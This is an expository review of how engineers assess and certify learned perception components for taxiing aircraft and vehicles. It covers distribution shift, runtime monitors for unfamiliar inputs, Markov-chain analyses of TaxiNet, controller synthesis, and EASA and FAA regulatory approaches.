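Engineers who do not know the future mix of conditions can require the component to meet its limit in each condition separately. Patel and Jung show that the component then meets the limit under any mix of those conditions, provided that each scan belongs to only one condition and the scans within each condition resemble those in service.

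That proviso is often the weak point. The wet images may all come from an airport with fresh paint, while the new airport's markings are worn. Reweighting would give the old wet images more influence without making them more like the new ones. It also cannot help with snow if the test data contain no images of snow, because calculating the weight would require dividing by zero.

A sampling plan has the same limitation. Under the method of Werner and colleagues, engineers assume that attributes missing from the system's table have no effect, and must then validate that assumption. Experts are expected to review the learned component's own table, but they can add only the conditions they think of. If nobody lists the flicker of a new type of runway light, the plan will not sample it and weighting will not correct for the omission.

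### Measured losses of accuracy

Recent experiments show how large the effect of a shift can be. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to detect runways and tested it on 2,212 simulated images of unfamiliar runways. They then used software to add fog, blur, noise and other disturbances to the same images. They counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there.

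| Change | Error measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | Images with an error | 20% | 24% | Dario and colleagues |
| Heavy fog | Images with an error | 20% | 29% | Dario and colleagues |
| Strong defocus | Images with an error | 20% | 62% | Dario and colleagues |
| Strong noise | Images with an error | 20% | 82% | Dario and colleagues |
| Near to far, KITTI | Detections that are wrong | 34% | 76% | Patel and Jung |
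| Near to far, nuScenes | Detections that are wrong | 19% | 51% | Patel and Jung |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | Detections that are wrong | 33% | 42% | Patel and Jung |

The artificial fog reduced performance less than the noise did, but real fog might not behave like fog added by software. The rain results use real scans, but they come from only 24 recordings, which also differ from the clear-weather recordings in location and traffic. Some detections counted as wrong may be real cars that the annotators left unlabelled.

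Changing the simulator can affect a network's performance as much as changing the weather. Bougacha and colleagues found that a network trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. The network trained on all five sources did best on average. Success in one simulator is therefore weak evidence of success in another, and presumably weaker evidence of success in real operation.

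The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of an uncertainty score, can hide such a shift. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In Patel and Jung's rain test, the area was 0.84 in clear weather and 0.86 in rain. But with a cut-off chosen in clear weather, the average share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9% to 17%. The score ranked detections as well as before, but the rain scans contained more wrong detections, and these errors were distributed differently across scans.

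### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can add a run-time monitor that raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. In principle, the monitor could catch even conditions that nobody listed.

In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos describes a detector for unfamiliar images that uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then rebuild it. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones. The detector compares the rebuilding error for a new image with the errors for a set of familiar images that were set aside. If 1% of those images have an error at least as large, the new image gets a *p*-value of 0.01.

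One small *p*-value could be chance, so the detector rebuilds the image several times with slight random variations and combines the results into

*M* = ∫ ∏ *ε* *pₖ*^(*ε*−1) d*ε*, for *ε* from 0 to 1.

Many small values make *M* very large. Ten values of 0.5 give an *M* of 0.2, while ten values of 0.01 give about 180 million. The alarm triggers when a running total of *M*, minus a fixed allowance at each step, passes a threshold.

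Successive camera images are also correlated, so Koutsoukos notes that *M* would keep growing even in familiar conditions if the detector multiplied their results together. The detector avoids this by rebuilding one image several times. Another version uses only a short window of recent images.

Koutsoukos tested a related detector on airport images from Boeing. The training images showed aircraft and ground vehicles, and the test added people as the unfamiliar class. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.85, which means that if one image of a person and one of a known object were picked at random, the detector would rate the person as less familiar about 85% of the time. This is useful, but far less reliable than a monitor that compares a position with a boundary.

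Dario and colleagues tried three kinds of monitor on their runway detector. A domain monitor compared the aircraft's position and angles with the permitted ranges. An input monitor rejected images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or number of edges. A model monitor checked for unusual values near the network's output. The percentages below follow from their published results on the undisturbed images.

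| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of errors caught | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Input | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Model | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught about half of the errors, but they rejected two in five images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The error rate among the accepted images was only slightly lower than without any monitor. The domain monitor should be judged less harshly on these results, because its job is to reject images outside the permitted ranges even when the network is right.

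The input monitor did much better against some disturbances than others. It rejected every image with strong noise or strong defocus, and so caught every error in them, but it caught only 16% of the errors under a moderate frosted-glass effect. The model monitor caught only 6% of the errors under strong noise, the condition in which the network was wrong most often. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

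Better detectors would reduce the false alarms, but they flag only unfamiliar images, so they would still miss the errors a network can make on images that look ordinary. Also, engineers can measure a detector's miss rate only on unfamiliar images they already have. Koutsoukos used people as the unfamiliar class and Dario and colleagues used fog and blur, but neither result gives the miss rate for a condition nobody has thought of.

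### Comparing forecasts with service

All of these experiments used stored or simulated images. Developers could provide stronger evidence by publishing forecasts before deployment and then comparing them with what happens in service. Patel and Jung used a similar safeguard in the laboratory by recording and dating their main limits and predictions before computing any results.

For a taxiing aircraft, the forecast could state the error rate in each listed condition, the share of operations in each condition, and how often the detector of unfamiliar inputs should raise an alarm. Operators would then save one random image from each of many approaches and have people label the images. The sample should include images that the detector accepted, since errors on those images produce no warning.

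Separate figures for each condition would show why a forecast failed. Suppose developers predict an error rate of 1% on dry runways and 8% on wet ones, with 10% of images wet, for an overall rate of 1.7%. In service, the overall rate is 3.8%. If 40% of the images were wet and both error rates were as predicted, only the predicted mix was wrong, and reweighting the two rates would have corrected the forecast. If 10% were wet but the network got 29% of those wrong, the test data were missing something about wet runways.

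Operators could check forecasts for whole approaches in the same way. If a component is correctly forecast to miss an average of two signs per 10,000 independent approaches, it would miss ten or more in only about one in 20,000 sets of 10,000 approaches, so finding ten misses would be strong evidence against the forecast.

One successful forecast would be little evidence about the next component, but a collection of forecasts would show how far engineers can trust test results. If the error rates in service rarely exceeded twice the forecast, engineers could add that margin to their bounds. If a few exceeded it by a factor of 50, as in the No Entry example, a modest margin would not be enough.

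## Whether a component's error rate predicts the system's safety

Even if an error rate measured in tests holds in service, how often an aircraft gets into danger also depends on when the errors occur and how the controller and the aircraft respond to them.

### Two detectors with the same accuracy

Suppose gusts sometimes push a taxiing aircraft off centre, and the aircraft leaves the runway if its camera-based detector misses the deviation. Detector A is right on 99% of images taken on centre and 91% of images taken off centre. Detector B has these figures reversed. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of image, each detector is right 95% of the time. But when a gust pushes the aircraft off centre, it leaves the runway 9% of the time with A and 1% of the time with B.

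Matching the test set to real use makes the comparison more misleading. If the aircraft is off centre in 1% of images, A is wrong on 1.1% of all images and B on 8.9%. A failure probability calculated over all images would rank A as safer, although A is the more dangerous detector. Pai avoids this problem in the No Entry example by considering only images that contain a sign.

B's false alarms may also be dangerous. B reports an excursion on 9% of the images taken on centre, and the controller then steers when it should not. Suppose each false alarm pushes the aircraft off centre, and gusts also push it off centre on 1% of steps. An aircraft on centre then moves off centre with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.02 per step with A, and 1 − 0.99 × 0.91 = 0.099 with B. Multiplying by the miss rates gives a probability of leaving the runway of 0.0018 with A and 0.00099 with B. B is still safer,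 but by a factor of less than two instead of nine. Engineers cannot tell which factor applies without a model of how the aircraft responds to a false alarm.

### From an error table to a system probability

A common method replaces the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities. Each row represents a true situation and lists the probability of each possible estimate. Developers already collect the necessary counts in a confusion matrix, which shows how often the network produces each estimate in each true situation. The table's size does not depend on the number of parameters in the network.

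Engineers then join the table to models of the controller and the vehicle. The result is a Markov chain, a stochastic process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. If α(*s*, *y*) is the probability that the network gives estimate *y* in true state *s*, then

P(*s* → *s*′) = Σ α(*s*, *y*),

where the sum runs over every estimate *y* that makes the controller move the vehicle from *s* to *s*′.

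In the gust example without harmful false alarms, the chain has three states: on centre, off centre and off the runway. A gust moves the aircraft off centre with probability 0.01 per step. At the next step, the aircraft returns to centre if the detector registers the deviation and leaves the runway if not. After 100 steps, the probability of having left the runway is 8.5% with detector A and 1.0% with B.

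For larger chains, engineers use a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the probability of reaching a specified state. This calculation takes place before the aircraft moves, whereas the Bayesian model of Asaadi and colleagues tracks one aircraft's position from its camera images.

### The analysis of a taxiing network

*Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's offset and heading from images of a taxiway. Boeing supplied 11,108 labelled images and two requirements: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, and its heading within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction.

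The researchers divided the permitted offsets into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and the headings into three. They built one error table for offset and another for heading. The heading table follows from their published counts:

| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
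| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The network chooses the correct heading band for 70% of all images, but it recognises almost all left headings and only about half of the right ones. It also mistakes 10.7% of right headings for left ones, which could make the controller turn the aircraft further right.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a run-time guard. They derived rules from values inside the network that tended to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image breaks a rule, the system takes another image. After a set number of consecutive failures, it hands over to a fail-safe mechanism such as the pilot. About 82% of the images passed, and the researchers recalculated the error tables using only those images.

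They plotted the resulting probabilities for an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead. Multiplying out their published model for three moves gives these approximate figures:

| Event within three moves | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Exceeding the heading limit | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The guard roughly halves both probabilities, but they remain far too high for an aircraft without a pilot. The system was at an early stage. Boeing was more interested in the trends than the exact figures, and was already using the error tables to guide retraining.

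The table entries are estimates. For example, the 67.5% for straight headings has a 95% confidence interval of about 66.4% to 68.6%, if the images are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a program called FACT to carry the uncertainty in every row through the Markov chain, which gave an interval for each final probability. The intervals were narrower with the guard. However, the calculation could not go beyond three moves within two hours.

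This calculation also omits any mistake that never occurred in the data, such as estimating a right heading when the true heading was left. A mistake with no cases in 2,101 images could still have a true rate of up to 0.14%, at 95% confidence. The intervals therefore do not cover a kind of mistake that might be rare but especially dangerous.

### Which errors matter

A companion paper, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), divides the taxiway into three bands instead of five, with the middle band extending 2.7 metres on each side of the centreline. TaxiNet recognises the middle band 96% of the time, the right band 60% and the left band 32%, so it resembles detector A. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute its better performance near the centreline to training images that mostly showed an aircraft following the line.

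Some of the network's errors do no harm because the controller responds as it would to a correct estimate. In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu considers an aircraft that is in the right band and heading right. The controller should turn left. It does so if the network estimates both band and heading correctly, but also if the network mistakes the right band for the middle one or the right heading for a straight one. Under the model's assumption that errors in band and heading are independent, both estimates are correct only 31% of the time, but the controller turns left 74% of the time.

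Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) used confusion matrices to calculate how likely a system is to meet a formally stated requirement. In later work, Badithela and colleagues chose the matrices' categories to suit the requirement and the controller. If a car stops for pedestrians and cyclists alike, mistaking one for the other does not affect whether it stops, so one category can cover both. They also made separate matrices for different distances.

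An invented example shows why distance matters. Detector C misses a pedestrian in 30% of distant images and 1% of nearer ones, and detector D misses 10% of both. C's average miss rate is 15.5%, compared with D's 10%. But if the car takes one image at each distance, the errors are independent and a detection in either image gives it time to stop, C is safer because it misses the pedestrian in both images only 0.3% of the time, compared with 1% for D.

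Other researchers include the consequences of an error in the detector's score. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) argues that a car must detect a vehicle that affects its planned path, while missing an irrelevant one may not matter. Its measure, Critical Average Precision, therefore gives more weight to critical objects. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) also accounts for detection time. In its simulated results, a recall (the share of objects detected) of 0.50 went with a safety score of 0.47, while a recall of 0.35 went with a higher score of 0.58. *EPSM* (2025) combines scores for detecting objects and lanes.

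These scores can help developers choose between detectors, but they are not probabilities of an accident, so engineers cannot compare them with a safety target. Both 2025 papers acknowledge that their scores cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

### Controllers that allow for perception errors

If engineers know which estimates are unreliable, they can design the controller to respond more cautiously to them. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called DeepDECS. It starts with a Markov chain that assumes perfect perception, adds the error table, and searches for controllers that meet the requirements. It then keeps those with the best trade-offs, such as the fewest collisions for a given journey time.

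Calinescu and colleagues' main example is a mobile robot that may meet another moving object at each waypoint. A network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to proceed or wait. The robot must have at least a 0.9 probability of completing its journey without a collision. They also check how confident the network is in each prediction, which gives the controller four cases to distinguish.

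They tested the network on 49,000 examples. In their model, an object is present 80% of the time, and 25% of those encounters put the robot on a collision course. Combining the 25% with the test counts gives the following probabilities:

| Prediction | Confidence check | Probability of a collision course |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Passed | 82% |
| Collision | Failed | 46% |
| Clear | Failed | 9.6% |
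| Clear | Passed | 1.8% |

These figures use the paper's general formula. The paper's printed example divides by different totals, so its four probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1.

A robot that never waits collides at 20% of waypoints, which breaks the requirement. If it waits whenever the network predicts a collision, and checks again after each wait, the collision probability falls to 2.8% and it waits 0.46 times on average. If it proceeds only when the network confidently predicts no collision, the probability falls to 1.2%, but the average rises to 0.81 waits. The better choice depends on how harmful a delay is compared with a collision.

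Calinescu and colleagues proved that, in the model, a controller with imperfect perception cannot do better than the best one with perfect perception, and adding another check never makes the best available controller worse. They evaluated the method in simulation, on the robot and on a system for keeping drivers attentive in partly automated cars.

*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends this kind of control by updating the network and the controller while the robot is in service. One copy of the software controls the robot while an inactive copy receives the update, so the robot does not have to stop. Updating both keeps the controller matched to the retrained network, provided the new error table comes from representative data.

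*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction to give the controller a set of possible states instead of one estimate. The controller may take only actions that are safe for every state in the set. This helps protect the system even when the most likely estimate is wrong, but a large set may leave the controller with no useful action.

### When one table covers unlike situations

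Păsăreanu and colleagues assumed that the images were representative and that conditions did not change, and they described their result as an average-case analysis. Such an average can hide large differences between conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and found that the network estimated heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones.

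They then modelled two periods of 20 steps each, with a separate error table for each kind of lighting. The aircraft started centred and straight with probability at least 0.9. The table gives the highest probability of an unsafe deviation for any start that meets this condition:

| First period | Second period | Probability of an unsafe deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
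| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | Pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled result of 30.7% is close to the weighted average of the all-bright and all-dark results. The accuracy figures imply that about 43% of the images were bright, which gives an average of 33%. But the pooled result is ten times the risk on a bright day and little more than half the risk in the dark. An operator who saw only the pooled figure might ban safe operation by day or underestimate the danger at night.

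In service, nobody may know the order of the conditions in advance. If every possible period has an error probability of at most *ε*, whatever the order, Watson and colleagues limit the total over *k* periods to

1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ.

With *ε* = 0.01 and 20 periods, the limit is 18%. The rule also requires proof that each period leaves the aircraft in a state where the same bound applies to the next period. The rule is sound but can greatly overstate the risk.

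Separate tables also showed that the simulated model car was unexpectedly weak on left turns. When it had at least a 0.9 probability of starting exactly in the centre of the track and facing straight ahead, its highest error probability was 6.9% over four right turns but 33.8% over four left turns. Engineers could allow the car on a clockwise circuit and improve it before trying the other direction.

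Error rates can vary even within a single band of distances. Suppose a braking system's detector misses 2% of obstacles at 10 metres and 20% at 20 metres. A table with one entry for the whole band might give 11%, which is too high at 10 metres and too low at 20. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces such entries with intervals that account for both differences within a band and limited data. A model checker then calculates the worst result the intervals permit. In tests of automatic braking, including some with a neural detector in a driving simulator, these models gave conservative safety estimates where simpler ones did not.

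Intervals can also help engineers decide whether an analysis applies in a new environment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) first verifies a system for a range of error probabilities, then uses data from the new environment to calculate how likely the error probabilities there are to lie within that range.

Suppose the range for a detector's miss rate is 1% to 3%, and the detector misses 3 of 200 independent obstacles in the new environment. If all miss rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the true rate has a 71% chance of being in that range. Widening the range to 0–5% raises this to 99%, but the system then has to be safe enough at a miss rate of 5%. Peper and colleagues report both probabilities instead of combining them into one. They tested the method on an artificial waypoint-following task and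 a simulated car that has to climb a hill.

### Errors that persist and vehicles that behave differently

A basic error table treats each estimate as independent of the last, although a network that misreads one image will often misread the next. The model of the TaxiNet guard makes the same assumption about repeated checks. An image fails its check with probability 17.9%, so the model gives three consecutive failures a probability of 0.6%. If the condition that caused the first failure always persisted, that probability would be 17.9%, and the system would hand over to the pilot far more often than predicted. A similar problem arises if the waiting robot looks at the same object again and repeats its mistake.

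Engineers can include persistent conditions in the Markov chain by adding a state for glare, or one for whether the last estimate was wrong. But more states require more data. TaxiNet's five offset bands and three heading bands combine in 15 ways. Four lighting conditions would raise that to 60 combinations, with an average of 185 of the 11,108 images for each. Even if the network made no errors on 185 independent images, its true error rate could be as high as 1.6% at 95% confidence.

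The vehicle model also affects the answer, as the two analyses of TaxiNet show. In the version with three offset bands, one wrong turn takes a centred aircraft into an outer band, heading outwards, and one more wrong response takes it past a limit. Multiplying the published probabilities along these paths gives a 7.7% chance of breaking a limit within two moves. In the five-band version, the chance is at most 2.6% even after three moves. Both versions use the same heading table. Much of the difference probably comes from the coarser bands, which give the aircraft fewer chances to recover.

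Păsăreanu and colleagues planned to use finer bands and check their results by simulation. A finer model might still be wrong about tyre grip, gusts or the delay before the aircraft responds. A model checker calculates probabilities only for the chain it is given, so a precise answer is no evidence that the chain behaves like the aircraft.

### Comparing the model with real taxi runs

The evidence for these methods comes from stored images and simulators. For a stronger test, engineers could publish predictions for a taxiing aircraft and then record its true position, the network's estimates and the steering commands on hundreds of supervised runs.

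Engineers could test the model without waiting for an aircraft to leave the runway, because the same Markov chain also predicts more common events, such as drifting more than 4 metres from the centreline. If it gave a 3% chance of this per run, they would expect about 12 cases in 400 runs. Finding 25 would be strong evidence against the model. If the prediction were correct and the runs were independent, 25 or more cases would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 sets of 400 runs.

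The recordings could also help locate the fault. Engineers would first compare the network's errors with each row of the table. If the rates matched but excursions were too common, they could feed the recorded sequences of estimates into the vehicle model. If the model then produced the observed number of excursions, the likely fault would be the assumption that errors are independent. If it did not, they would examine how the model represents steering and movement.

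Engineers could also compare two detectors on the same routes. If the chain correctly predicted which one allowed fewer excursions, and did so again for other pairs, developers could use it to choose between detectors even if its absolute probabilities were wrong by a factor of two or three. To show that a system meets a safety target, they would also need accurate absolute probabilities.

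## What aviation authorities require and have approved

A manufacturer that wants to put a learned component on a certified aircraft must satisfy EASA in Europe or the FAA in the United States. EASA began by writing general objectives for all such components, while the FAA began by working on individual projects with the companies that proposed them. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "top-down, standards-first" and the American one "bottom-up, applications-first". Both agencies draw on several of the four positions, and both want to start with functions whose failure would do little harm.

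### From learning theory to a proposed European rule

Between July 2019 and March 2020, EASA worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software, on how much worse a network might perform in service than during development, using a camera system that guides landings as the example. A follow-up project, on a network that detects other aircraft, ended in May 2021. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe both projects in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*. In their view, nobody can guarantee performance on new inputs unless those inputs fit the distribution identified during development, so they also studied ways to detect unfamiliar inputs in flight. The work gave EASA the W-shaped development process and a statistical way to describe a network's performance.

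EASA drew on these projects for a concept paper published in December 2021. A concept paper is not binding, but EASA can make its contents mandatory for a project through a special condition, an extra requirement for a feature that existing rules do not cover. EASA did this for small aeroplanes in *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after receiving a proposal for a system with a neural network. Applicants had to show that they met every applicable objective in the concept paper. Issuing a special condition does not mean that EASA has approved the system.

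In March 2024, EASA published Issue 2, which sorts applications into three AI levels according to how people and machines share the work. At Level 1, a person makes the decisions and carries them out with the system's help. At Level 2, the system may choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. Level 3 gives the system more authority, and EASA left it for later. The development assurance levels, from A to E, still indicate how dangerous a failure would be, since the AI levels do not.

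EASA will initially reject any learned component that contains an item at level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. There is little operating experience with such components, and engineers lack ways to meet some of the harder objectives at those levels. EASA plans to revisit this limit. It limits models trained by unsupervised learning, which find patterns in unlabelled data, to level D or below, and it rejects models that keep learning in service.

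EASA (2026) opened a proposed Issue 3 for comment in June 2026 and closed the consultation on 12 August. The draft covers Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. EASA calls it the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

EASA is developing binding rules separately. On 10 November 2025, it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which turns the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into specifications for aviation. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes the first proposal as "initially limiting the criticality level" of AI systems and preventing continuous learning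 in safety-related ones. EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and listed no second one among the agency's recent work. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* gives 2027 as the end of the phase that includes this rulemaking.

### Failure rates for networks but not for software

In 2023, Pai complained that EASA accepted failure rates for trained models but not for software. The wording of Issue 2, published the next year, supports the complaint. EASA writes that in conventional systems only hardware fails randomly, and that the reliability of software is "not quantified per se". But it wants performance metrics for learned components to provide "a conservative estimation of the probability of occurrence" of each failure mode whenever the safety assessment is quantitative.

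EASA also suggests how to produce that estimate. The applicant lists the ways the component can fail, chooses a metric for each, and adds a margin in case the model performs worse on new data. The applicant then works out how any later processing changes the result. For example, if a network misses the No Entry sign in 8% of its development images, and the applicant can show that the rate in service will be at most 2 percentage points higher, the applicant would use 10%. If simple software then confirms a sign after six detections in 12 independent images, Pai's formula gives one missed sign in 20,000 approaches.

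This is close to Pai's method and reflects the view that a fixed model has a failure probability. EASA cautions that such errors are averages, and suggests that applicants look for parts of the operational design domain where the error is unusually high. They can then restrict the system's use there or change its design.

EASA justifies the special treatment by the "statistical nature" and complexity of machine learning. This reason is weak when the model is frozen, because a frozen model is as deterministic as conventional software. A better reason is that developers can usually measure a network's error rate but not a conventional program's. EASA's statement about software describes industry practice and does not deny that a program could have a failure probability, so it is compatible with EASA's statement about machine learning. However, EASA has not explained why a measured error rate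 should count for one kind of deterministic program and not for another.

EASA's examples of aleatory uncertainty are sensor noise, wrong labels and errors in collecting data. They don't include the random variation in which scenes the camera captures, which is where a frozen model's failure probability comes from. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analyses is challenging and needs further investigation.

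EASA requires development assurance as well as the estimate. A component at level C still has to go through the W-shaped process, however low its measured error rate. EASA thus treats a model both as software and as a component with a failure probability.

### The demand for a generalisation bound

EASA's objective LM-04 requires applicants to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". Such a bound is an upper limit on the gap between the error engineers measure during development and the error in service. There is a small probability *δ* that the gap exceeds this limit because the data were unrepresentative by chance.

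EASA gives an example from learning theory:

gap < √((*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*),

where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the VC dimension of the type of model. The VC dimension measures complexity. It is the largest number of inputs for which some version of the model could produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers.

For a model with a VC dimension of 1,000, which is small for a neural network, and 100,000 training examples, the formula gives a gap of 0.23 at *δ* = 0.001. A model that gets 2% of its training examples wrong could therefore get 25% wrong in service. Reducing the gap to 0.012, the tolerance in Pai's example, would take about 84 million training examples. Pai needed only 26,393 test images for the same tolerance and *δ*. The VC bound requires more data because it has to cover every model that training might have produced, whereas a test on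 fresh images concerns only the trained model.

EASA accepts that bounds of this kind are often too loose for large networks. It lets applicants use a bound from testing instead, which requires a large test set in addition to the training data. Under a related objective, LM-14, applicants then verify the bound on the test set. If they calculated the bound from that set, the check would add nothing without more data.

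EASA hoped for better methods from MLEAP, a two-year research project that it commissioned from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The project ended in 2024. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues reviewed the published bounds and tested methods on three aviation tasks. The first was to transcribe air traffic controllers' instructions, with a target of at most 10% wrong words. The second was to find damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third was to reproduce the tables of a drone collision-avoidance system with a neural network.

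They found that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation. Networks that score better on such a measure tend to do worse on new data, so an applicant who relied on it could pick the wrong network. They also list misunderstanding generalisation bounds as a common pitfall in practice.

Their results on data matter just as much for LM-04, because every bound assumes that the data represent real use. Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the methods they tried could isolate even some of these factors. They call the information from all the methods "fuzzy" and say experts must interpret it, but they consider the methods useful for organising an assessment. For a large network, a separate test set remains the most practical way to meet the objective,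 and its value depends on expert judgement about whether the data resemble those seen in operation.

### Requirements for the rest of the system

EASA expects monitors to detect when the learned component receives inputs outside the operational design domain, and other functions to keep the aircraft safe when that happens. If an applicant uses two components for redundancy, EASA wants evidence that their errors are uncorrelated.

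EASA also recognises that an applicant may be unable to explain a network well enough to meet every objective, and allows changes to the system's architecture to reduce the remaining risk. This partly follows the view that safety should not rest on the learned component. However, applicants cannot use such changes to make up for gaps in the safety assessment itself, and they cannot lower the assurance level of items inside a learned component. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that requirements for a learned part are not relaxed merely because it is a small piece of a larger system. ASTM's run-time assurance standard is less strict and allows a network a lower level if the monitor, switch and backup meet the higher one.

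After approval, applicants have to record data from service and set thresholds that show when a design assumption no longer holds. EASA suggests repeating the original safety analysis with the new data as one way to do this, much as Denney and Pai do in their dynamic assurance cases. EASA's three safety-assessment objectives do not require a model of how errors build up as an aircraft moves. Of the four positions, the view of the whole system as a stochastic process has influenced these objectives the least.

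### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) separates learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. Developers may retrain a learned system on data from service, but every new version has to go through safety assurance before it flies, which limits how often they can update it.

Nobody could examine every version of a learning system, so engineers would have to assure the learning itself. The FAA suggested this might need new regulations, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification. It gave such systems low priority and expected them to remain a research topic for more than three years.

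The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems. Those regulations require equipment to perform its intended function and designers to limit the effects of failures, whatever the technology. The FAA does not expect its software guidance to be adequate, because designers cannot trace a network's weights to requirements. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page states that assurance of machine learning "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

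To fill the gap, the agency proposes treating the trained model as a mathematical function, which needs new methods, and its implementation in code as "entirely traditional". The W-shaped process is divided in the same way, and its second half treats the implementation as software. The FAA is also studying three broad properties with NASA. Roughly, engineers would show that they have described the right behaviour (intent), that the system behaves that way (correctness), and that anything else it does is harmless (innocuity). The FAA regards innocuity as the hardest to show for AI, because engineers may not be able to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance.

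The roadmap treats run-time assurance as a subject for research. FAA staff ask why a designer would keep a backup in reserve, instead of using it all the time, if it can guarantee safe performance. For a taxiing aircraft, a backup that brakes to a stop is safe but cannot taxi the aircraft to the gate. The question is harder to answer when the backup can do the whole job, because the learned component then has to offer some benefit that justifies the added risk.

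The two agencies also describe AI differently. EASA's examples of Level 2 include a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a human pilot. The FAA insists that AI cannot be a co-pilot, because such language blurs who is responsible. The FAA holds the system's designer accountable for performance, while EASA keeps the human user accountable at Levels 1 and 2.

### Six measurements and a complaint about process

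In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that it wants applicants to turn into requirements and then measure. The definitions below come from Bezzecchi and colleagues. The examples are invented and involve a network that recommends a cruising altitude.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data | Average difference from the correct altitude |
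| Behaviour | The output inside and outside the operational design domain | The recommendation for an aircraft above its permitted weight |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in predictions | Average error on flights not used in development |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence that the average error is below 200 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | The effect of a one-degree change in temperature |
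| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Whether the data include heavy aircraft in warm air |

Expected error and level of confidence reflect the view that a fixed model has a measurable failure rate. Sensitivity and behaviour also fit the software view, because engineers can study them without knowing how often each input occurs. None of the six describes how errors accumulate over a flight.

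The FAA counts output as unintended behaviour only when the input lies outside the domain. If a network misreads an image of a wet runway that lies inside the domain, the mistake therefore does not count as unintended behaviour. It appears only in the error statistics, where a good average can hide it.

Because of this emphasis on measurement, the FAA objects that ED-324/ARP6983, the draft joint standard, concentrates too much on how a component is developed and too little on evaluating the component that goes into the aircraft. The reasoning is in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (2025), where Pham, the FAA's chief adviser on machine learning, argues that an item's requirements come from the system around it and do not depend on how a developer chooses to build it, so its verification should not depend on that choice either.

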